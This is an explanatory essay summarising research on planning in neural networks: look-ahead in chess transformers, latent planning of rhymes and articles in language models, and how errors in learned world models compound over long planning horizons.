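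This network also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. Training scored all of Stockfish's forced wins as a 100% chance of winning, so a checkmate in three moves scored the same as a checkmate in five. The network had no memory of its previous moves, so it couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. It could switch from one winning plan to another and occasionally fail to win.

Unfamiliar positions are a better test, because general knowledge of how pieces move should transfer to them more easily than stored combinations would. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network to copy Stockfish's best move but excluded some kinds of positions, such as those with three white queens. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles of the excluded kinds, close to its 58.8% on ordinary puzzles.

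It did worse when the whole game changed. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. In Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a version of Stockfish built for chess variants, though about 96% of its moves were still legal. So the network could apply the rules it had learned in new settings, but much of its strategy depended on familiar ones. Its ability to apply the rules counts against pure memorisation, and its losses don't rule out planning, because a planner with a poor value estimate for Horde would also lose. Cruz suggests testing Leela's look-ahead under modified rules, which would help distinguish planning from memorisation more directly.

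The two readings are more similar than they sound. Leela's rook heads encode reusable rules about how rooks move, and applying those rules to a rook that isn't on h4 yet predicts a consequence of moving it there. The evidence supports short look-ahead along forcing lines, built from such rules and probably mixed with stored combinations. It doesn't show a general search procedure that works equally well in any position.

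### How far one pass can look

On some problems, a single layer can add many steps of look-ahead. Suppose a network must find which points in a graph can be reached from each other point. If every point stores which points lie within four steps, one layer can combine these records to cover eight steps. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that trained transformers do something like this at all points at once, although learning this becomes harder as graphs grow. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with $k \ge 3$ layers can check for a route to the goal up to $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) also derives exponential growth for chains of reasoning, with a maximum between $2^{L-1}-1$ and $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ steps for $L$ layers.

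Other problems have no such shortcut, or at least training doesn't find one. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, each according to its neighbours. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) reports that a transformer needed two or three more layers for each additional step it predicted ahead.

| Layers | Graph search, steps ahead (proved possible) | Cellular automaton, steps ahead (trained networks) |
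|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 17 | 3 |
| 10 | 129 | 4 |

Chess is probably more like the automaton, because each move changes the board on which the next one is played. By the graph formula, Leela's 15 layers would be enough to look ahead 4,097 steps, but its look-ahead signal is faint at the seventh move. Limited depth may not be the only reason the signal is faint, since longer forced lines are rare and training may seldom reward finding them. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller network and found puzzle accuracy of 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, but they kept the total number of weights fixed, so the deeper networks were also narrower.

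A network can learn to look far fewer steps ahead than its layers could compute. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) returned to the star graphs on which next-token training had failed, and trained each model on branches of a single length. A small eight-layer transformer learned to look up to three steps ahead, and adding layers didn't help. GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model, reached five steps after further training. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, reached seven from examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because Xu and colleagues counted any accuracy detectably above guessing as success.

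Large models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. But models that had learned the five-step version could handle up to eight steps without more training, so the longer computation did fit into a single pass. Direct training had failed to find it because a partly correct procedure received no credit. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the path backward from the goal, the models solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

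## How language models prepare for words they have not yet written

Leela's network has to do all its looking ahead in a single pass, but a language model runs a new pass for every token it writes, and in each pass its attention heads can read activations from earlier tokens. What the model computes at one token can therefore influence another much later. For example, if it selects a rhyme at the end of one line, its attention heads can still read that information at the end of the next.

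Training also favors storing information that helps predict later tokens. When the model predicts a late token badly, gradient descent adjusts how the model processes the earlier tokens that the prediction drew on. Sometimes even the next token depends on a later one. For example, a model can't reliably choose between "a" and "an" without some idea of the word that follows.

Language models do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's the plan?* that models could plan in simple ways, as people do when they speak, and that writing a rhyming line doesn't take much planning ability.

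### Two definitions of latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning latently if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept at some point after the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

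In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it has not planned backward by choosing earlier words to lead to "Austin".

These conditions exclude cases that would count as planning on probe evidence alone. Hanna and Ameisen asked several models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe could often tell which animal was coming before the sentence began. The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. That animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases. The words before the animal's name didn't prepare for a particular animal either,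 since the "small, curious" in "small, curious fox" would fit many other animals.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses a different pair of criteria. First, some component of the activations must point toward a specific token that the model will write later. Second, subtracting this component must change the next token and at least one token between it and the later token, and must keep the later token from appearing.

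In one example, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, was writing a program to sort pairs by their second element. It had written `sorted(marks` and was about to add a comma, followed by an instruction to sort by element 1 (the second element, counting from 0). A component associated with "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that component, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

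The two definitions often agree, but Hanna and Ameisen require the words in between to make the planned word fit, while the second definition only requires them to change. The second definition is stricter in another way, because it requires a specific token, and a model might plan only for a sound or a topic.

Neither definition requires the model to compare alternatives. A model that represents one future word and writes toward it would satisfy both, but it would fail the evaluation clause of the three-part test. Most of the evidence on latent planning therefore concerns whether a future word can influence earlier ones, which is only part of planning in the fuller sense.

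### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model continues a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an", because the natural answer is "accountant".

The individual units in a language model are often hard to interpret, so to see how a model prepares for words it has not yet written, researchers split its activations into features. They used transcoders, which are separate networks, one per layer, each trained to imitate one block of the model in that layer. Each transcoder has 163,840 units, or features, and nearly all of them are zero on any given input, which encourages each feature to respond to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it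 makes more likely.

They can then switch a feature off by setting it to zero, or amplify it by multiplying its value. They calculate how much this would change the transcoder's output, add that change to the real block's output, and run the rest of the model as usual.

In Qwen-3 14B, features for accountants and accounting are active at the word "is". They activate features that promote the word "accountant", which activate features that promote "an". The accountant features respond to "accountant" in many kinds of contexts, so the model seems to have no special features for planned words.

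The accountant feature might instead raise the probability of "an" directly, as a side effect of how the model encodes the two words. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and amplifying the features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

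Another objection, which is harder to rule out, is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case it isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen point to a second task, in which the model reads that there were 5 dogs but 4 left, and must continue "Now there" with "is 1". The model is unlikely to treat "is 1" as a single word, yet features for the number 1 cause the larger models to write "is".

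They found something similar in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "a loaf of bread". They tested ten sentences that needed different measure words. When they swapped the planning features of one sentence for those of another, the measure word changed as expected in about 20% of cases in the least responsive model and 52% in the most responsive. Holding the other features fixed roughly halved the effect. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, which may be why more of the effect comes through the direct route here.

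### What changes with size

Every model wrote "a" correctly at least 80% of the time. "A" is the more common article, so a model that always writes it will usually be right. The models differed on the rarer words.

| Qwen-3 size | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed | Planning features active on "an" examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Fails | Few |
| 4B | Sometimes | Just below chance | Many when it succeeds, far fewer when it fails |
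| 8B | Sometimes | Always | Many when it succeeds, far fewer when it fails |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Always | Many in both cases |

The small models could do the arithmetic but did not use the answer in time to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still produced the right number, as in "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then took the examples where each model had failed and multiplied its planning features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, including in the 4B and 8B models. Amplifying random features did not help. In the examples where a model had succeeded, switching off the planning features made "an" less likely. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default and needs the plan only to write "an" instead.

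The mid-sized models already have a working connection from "accountant" to "an", but they often fail to activate "accountant" strongly enough to use it. Much of the planning mechanism exists in models that usually get the task wrong, so it would be misleading to say that planning suddenly appears at 14 billion parameters.

### Writing toward a rhyme

When a model chooses the article before a noun, the noun is only one word away, but a rhyme can be a whole line away. The model could plan the rhyming word early, or improvise and choose it only at the end of the line.

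In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise.

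The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in the line. They activated features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "a powerful habit" and had no comparison. They also tested each token in turn by suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" there and adding a feature for "green" taken from another poem. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

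When researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. A poem about rain, for instance, continued "And all the world is wet and green". This is strong evidence for both forward and backward planning. The presence of features for "rabbit" and "habit" together also suggests that the model considers more than one ending, though the experiments don't show how it chooses.

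It is less clear how often Haiku does this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning, or the features may not have captured its plan. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is.

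Other models can write couplets without planning the line. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found no component that met its criteria for planning. Features promoting "habit" began to affect the output only at the last word.

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete rhyming couplets from 985 first lines, which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model had written on 43 topics. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. In the larger models, the second line usually begins with little sign of planning. Late in the line, features that detect its approaching end become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The model then copies features for the sound it has to match. When the researchers amplified the end-detecting features early in the line, models above 0.6B produced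 the rhyme more than two tokens early.

To test whether the models plan ahead, researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those from a different couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is reasonably high given how often they normally rhyme.

A test for backward planning compared the original line with one the model wrote while steered toward a new rhyme. The last word was removed from each line, and the model completed both while steered toward the new rhyme. If the earlier words of the steered line had been chosen to lead to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more easily when completing that line. It did about equally well with both lines, although the 8B and 14B models showed a slight difference in the expected direction.

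In the larger models, the steering changed the line's wording more than random sampling would. The difference between the definitions matters here because changed wording is the criterion in the second one, but the new wording did not make the planned rhyme fit better.

### Disagreement about small models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and were more willing to conclude that models plan ahead. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

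Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words of the second line lead to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. For example, it might have to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" without seeing the first line, which ended in "brick". All 23 models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme at similar rates. The researchers conclude that even 1-billion-parameter models plan, though more weakly than large ones.

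The two studies are easier to reconcile if most of the preparation happens in the last few words. After "bathed in golden", "light" is almost inevitable, so a model could pass the deletion test by committing to "light" two or three words before the end. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads that read from the end of the first line and mainly affect the output at a few positions, usually late in the second line.

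Hanna and Ameisen saw hints of this kind of planning in Qwen-3. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they amplified such features during ordinary stories, the models sometimes added a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the phrase before it.

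The results also depend on how success is defined. Maar and colleagues asked questions whose answers took "a" or "an", and found that steering toward a different noun shifted the choice of article in all 23 models. A measurable shift is much easier to achieve than reliably writing "an" when the sentence needs it. I would call the small models' behaviour a weak tendency to prepare, which is compatible with both sets of results.

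### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan for the rhyme is found at the line break. A line break has no sound, so any information there about the rhyme must come from the model's own processing. The last word of the first line gives more ambiguous evidence of planning. Changing its activations could change the rhyme even in a model that doesn't plan ahead, because that model would still use the word when it needs a rhyme.

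*Where's the Plan?* compared the two locations in 14 models from three families. Probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the line break, and in the largest models they were clearly more accurate there than at the first word of the new line. The researchers then replaced the activations at one location with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model switched to that rhyme when they did this in every layer at once.

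| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B makes much use of the information at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, the position that matters for the rhyme shifts from the last word of the line to the line break, and five attention heads carry most of the information between them. The other models also encode the rhyme at the line break, but they use the last word to produce it. Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large to be due to chance.

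Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. Size alone therefore doesn't determine where a model stores the rhyme, since a 9-billion-parameter model uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter one does not. Nobody has established what makes the Gemma models different.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature at the line break strongly affected the next word, but only that word. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word opened the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the added word and "out" still fitted the original poem.

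Features can fail to capture a plan, so Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Jacopin's view, this limits how far the Haiku result extends but does not refute it.

The same experiments give reason for caution when comparing models by their features. Jacopin kept the steering procedure fixed, but the size of the effect varied by more than six orders of magnitude depending on the transcoder. An apparent difference between two models may therefore be partly due to the transcoders used to study them.

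### Evidence from a larger model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than Haiku. They trained one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description captured more of the information in the activations.

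The description of the model's activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". The successful edits are better evidence than the descriptions, which can contain invented details. The edits show that Opus 4.6 holds information at the line break that affects its rhyme. But the test used a single couplet that had been public since March 2025, so the model may have seen it in training.

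### Why planning arrives task by task

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning comes late because it is hard to learn. The model must both anticipate a word and learn how that word constrains the text before it, which differs from task to task. Knowing that "accountant" takes "an" does not help it write a line that ends in "laid". A small model may therefore use its limited capacity for simpler ways of reducing its errors first.

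On this account, a model should learn to plan earliest where the need is common and training penalizes mistakes heavily. "A" and "an" are far more common in English text than couplets. The Spanish version of the article task also fits this account. The models had to choose between "el" and "la", and even the largest got "la" right no more than about 60% of the time. They had far fewer active planning features than in English, and the ones they had often represented the English noun.

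The internal mechanisms also differ between tasks. The attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions; a different head matters most there. Researchers have found a recurring pattern in which a representation of the planned word activates features that prepare for it, but they have not found a single planner that handles every task.

Further training can strengthen planning, but not on every task. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions rhymed better and planned more than the base versions they came from. Among the Qwen-3 models, the base versions were slightly better at choosing "an", while the instruction-trained versions were much better at choosing "is", perhaps because their extra training included a lot of mathematics.

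Coding experiments with Gemma-2-2B suggest that the base model could already plan, and that instruction training made it better at settling on the right target. Of 60 problems that the instruction-trained model solved, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the rest. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it was planning toward both the correct "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model reached the right answer.

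Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan and that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs strengthens it, but none of these experiments isolates either effect.

### From one line to a long task

The experiments described here cover only one word or one line, while the strongest models of late 2026 can work through software tasks that take a skilled person a day. Rhymes are also unusually easy to plan for, because the first line sets the sound, the poem's form sets the position, and the model can satisfy both without predicting how anyone will respond. In a long task, the model must choose intermediate goals and revise them as results come in.

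Weak planning in Qwen-3 14B is poor evidence that much stronger models plan weakly, because planning tends to get stronger with model size and those models have had far more training on the results of their own actions. But we can't infer from this trend how far ahead they plan in their activations, especially since they can write their plans down and have less need to hold them internally.

Hanna and Ameisen could not study harder planning tasks because the models with suitable transcoders were not good enough at them. Their method also starts from a particular word and traces its causes, so it could miss a hidden goal that influences many decisions without producing any single word that reveals it. They propose starting instead from a pattern of activations that corresponds to a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, and tracing back from there to the model's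 goal.

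## What internal models get wrong, and how errors grow with the horizon

Most plans, unlike a plan for a rhyme, depend on predictions of how the environment will respond, and they fail when those predictions are wrong. Training makes an internal model accurate where accuracy lowered the loss, usually in situations that the training data contained. But a planner also has to judge actions it rarely takes, so it often needs predictions where it has the least data. Even a very capable agent may have learned little about rare outcomes, which is consistent with the theorem on general agents.

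### Valid turns and an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-east. Some transformers were trained on shortest routes and others on random walks. After training, nearly every turn the transformers generated was legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

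However, legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

They therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 for this kind of consistency and the random-walk network scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied, it contained streets with impossible orientations that passed over other streets.

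The researchers tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 51% of the time with 75% of its turns replaced.

Errors in a map drawn from a network's routes could mean that the network has a bad internal map, or that it has a good one but loses track of the taxi's position. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and found a good map. At 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. A probe given an intersection and a legal move identified the next intersection 89% of the time.

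The network makes mistakes when it fails to track the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections in fairly few dimensions, so the representations overlap, and a wrong intersection can become the most active when the signal for the right one weakens. The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in training met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the test. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

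The shortest-route network does have a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activations, although it did represent the direction of the destination. That direction and some knowledge of common routes may be enough until the taxi has to leave those routes. Shortest routes contain few examples of recovering from a wrong turn, so training did little to make the network learn the streets it would need.

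### A model fitted to one policy

MuZero's internal model learns to predict rewards, values and the moves that search will favour, along sequences of actions MuZero has taken. It doesn't have to predict the next board or screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a version of MuZero's loss pushes the model toward correct values for the policy that gathered the data. The result doesn't extend to other policies. To guarantee that planning finds the best policy, such a model would need correct values for every deterministic policy, and an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has about 95 trillion of them.

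*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards that MuZero's learned model predicted for different policies with the rewards those policies would really earn. The comparison used 30 agents trained on each of two simple control tasks and 20 trained on the Atari game Breakout. The predictions were generally too inaccurate for evaluating policies, and they got worse as the policy became less like MuZero's own. This limits how much planning can improve MuZero's policy, since any large improvement would require behaving differently.

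Throughout training, agents still did substantially better when they planned with search than when they acted directly from their policy networks. Some of this gain may come from the value network, which scores the positions where the search stops. MuZero's search also concentrates on moves to which the policy network gives high probability, and He and colleagues found that the model is more accurate for those moves. The search may therefore explore a good but unfamiliar move very little.

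### How errors build up

To look several steps ahead, a planner usually feeds each prediction back into the model, producing a rollout. After the first step, the model's input is already slightly wrong, and the model adds new errors. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes how these two sources of error magnify each other.

Suppose the model's prediction from any real state is off by at most $e$. Suppose also that the model is no more sensitive than $L$, meaning that when two input states differ by some distance, its predictions for them differ by at most $L$ times that distance. If the predicted state is off by $d_h$ after $h$ steps, then

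$$d_{h+1} \le L\,d_h + e.$$

The old error grows or shrinks by a factor of up to $L$, and the model adds up to $e$. Starting from a correct state, the error after $H$ steps is at most

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $eH$ when $L = 1$. The table gives this limit for $e = 0.01$.

| Sensitivity $L$ | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
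| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.87 | 455 |

Over long horizons, sensitivity matters much more than one-step accuracy. At $L = 1.2$, halving the one-step error allows only about four more steps before the limit on the error reaches the same size. A marble rolling around a bowl is easy to predict because it ends up near the bottom wherever it starts, while a broom balanced on its end is hard to predict because a slight change in its initial tilt can change which way it falls.

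Making a model less sensitive can increase $e$, so lower sensitivity isn't always better. If two real states stay one unit apart but the model predicts that they end up 0.9 apart, at least one prediction must be off by 0.05 or more. *HaM-World* (2026) describes how repeated predictions can shrink toward one another until the planner can no longer tell candidate plans apart. Predictions can also spread beyond the states seen in training, where the model's reward and value estimates are unreliable.

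A small error can produce an input that is impossible in the actual environment, such as a Sokoban agent standing halfway inside a wall. One-step training, like teacher forcing, gives the model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

### Predicting several steps at once

Asadi and colleagues avoid feeding predictions back into the model by training a separate function for each number of steps from 1 to $H$. Each function takes the real starting state and a sequence of actions, and predicts the state at the end. This reduces the factor on the main term of their bound on value-estimate error from $H(H-1)/2$ to $H-1$, or from 28 to 7 for eight steps. The improvement depends on the eight-step prediction not being much harder to learn than the one-step prediction.

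On three simple control tasks, policies trained with the multi-step model did at least as well as those trained with a one-step model. The multi-step model requires training $H$ functions instead of one, although the total running time in these experiments less than doubled. The functions for longer horizons also have to cover far more inputs, since with four possible actions there are 65,536 sequences of eight actions.

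A model that jumps straight to a distant state also skips the rewards along the way, which a planner usually needs. *Multi-timestep Models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps a one-step model but trains it on its errors several steps ahead. On a task of swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, this considerably improved long-range predictions, especially when the observations were noisy. However, a simple version that counted errors one and two steps ahead became worse at short-range prediction as it became better at long-range prediction.

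*HaM-World* uses a similar training loss. Over the horizons its planner uses, its rollout error was 45% of that of TD-MPC2, a strong earlier system. It also has a memory and a built-in structure borrowed from the physics of energy, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the training loss.

### From wrong predictions to wrong values

A wrong prediction affects a planner's choice only if it changes the estimated value of a plan. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much a policy's value in the model can differ from its value in the real environment.

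Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are off by at most $\epsilon_R$. For each state, add up the differences between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, and suppose this total is at most $\epsilon_T$. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original result, the two values then differ by at most

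$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to this horizon, while the effect of transition errors grows with its square, because the model can make a transition error at every step and each one can affect all the rewards that follow.

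For long horizons this limit is far too loose. An $\epsilon_T$ of 0.02 means that the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states. The usual proof lets the model misplace a further 1% at every step without end, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and the environment still agree, which is at least $0.99^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives a limit of

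$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

The table compares the two limits for a model with perfect rewards.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Probability misplaced per step | Highest possible value | Original limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.97 | 1% | 33 | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 100 | 495 | 83 |

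Nobody can improve on the new limit without further assumptions, because some environments reach it exactly. In one such environment, an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, the agent has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. At a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's estimate is about 50. The model's error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to about 0.98.

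In the real environment, a planner that adopts the policy its model rates best falls short of the optimal policy by at most twice this limit, even if its search favours plans the model overrates. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues for changing the objective models are trained on, because the limit is tight and better analysis can't remove its dependence on the horizon.

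The lemma also assumes that the model is nearly right everywhere, which training rarely achieves. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma with an extra term for how far the policy being evaluated differs from the policy that collected the data. This fits what happened with MuZero.

Another option is to predict the value of a plan directly, without simulating the steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares the two approaches on outcomes scored from 0 to 1. If a simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, its estimate after 20 steps can be off by 0.2, even if it scores the final state perfectly. A direct predictor doesn't accumulate error step by step, but its error may still be large for long plans. It also must be retrained when the goal changes, whereas a simulator can be reused.

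### Why a shorter horizon can help

A planner whose model was learned from little data may do better by looking less far ahead than the task seems to require. Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They judged policies by one discount factor but let the planner use a smaller one, which shortens its horizon. With few samples, the smaller factor could produce better policies even when they were judged by the larger one.

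Suppose a robot can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or try a door. If the door opens, the robot receives 0.1 at every later step, which is worth 9.9 at a discount factor of 0.99. The door opens only 5% of the time, and otherwise the robot gets nothing, so trying the door is worth about 0.5 on average and the robot should take the 1.

The robot doesn't know that the door has a 5% chance of opening and has to estimate this from five earlier attempts. There is a 23% chance that at least one of them succeeded. If so, the robot would estimate the chance at 20% or more, value another attempt at nearly 2 or more, and wrongly give up the certain reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the room behind the door is worth only 0.9, so the robot takes the certain reward whatever happened in the five attempts.

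A shorter horizon therefore works like regularisation, which is any measure that keeps a learner from fitting chance patterns in its data. Jiang and colleagues formalise this by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At a discount factor of zero, the planner always takes the best immediate reward, so there is only one such policy (ignoring ties) and the data can't change which policy the planner picks. The count never falls as the discount factor rises. When more policies could be optimal, a chance pattern in the data is more likely to make a bad one look best.

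A shorter horizon also makes the planner ignore distant rewards that are real. If the door opened half the time, the cautious robot would still take the reward of 1 and miss an option worth about 5. As the data improve, the best planning horizon gets closer to the one the task requires.

### Short rollouts and adjustable horizons

A planner can shorten its rollouts without ignoring the distant future. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2019) describes a method that starts from a recorded real state, rolls the model forward $H$ steps and adds a value estimate for everything after that. Model errors can then build up over only $H$ steps. But the result also depends on the value estimate, which may be wrong, and the designers have to choose $H$ for each task. A smaller $H$ usually works better where the environment is hard to model.

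A single horizon also works poorly when the model is more accurate in some states than in others. Xiao and colleagues train a second estimator to predict how much model error will build up from each state over each horizon. It learns like an ordinary value estimate, but with the model's error at each step in place of the reward. The agent then averages the results for different horizons, giving less weight to those with larger expected errors.

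One experiment compared fixed and adaptive planning horizons in a maze of four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. Learning diverged with a fixed horizon. With an adaptive horizon, the agent looked further ahead where the model was accurate, and it learned faster than an agent that didn't use the model.

This approach adds another thing to learn and a setting that controls how strongly expected errors reduce the weights. Even with a perfect model, the agent weights all horizons equally, so on average it looks only half as far ahead as it could. The error estimates come from recorded experience, so they are probably least reliable in places the agent has rarely visited.

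### When a more accurate model plans worse

Under all these bounds, smaller errors allow better guarantees, but the model with the smallest one-step error doesn't necessarily produce the best plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, August 2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel, found a case where it didn't. LeWorldModel encodes images as lists of numbers and learns to predict how actions change them. The paper tested three trained versions in an arena with two rooms and one door. Starting from a point in a recorded run, the agent had to reach the position that the recorded agent had reached either 25 or 100 steps later.

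| Version | One-step error | Near goals reached | Distant goals reached | Average final distance from distant goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| Original authors' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
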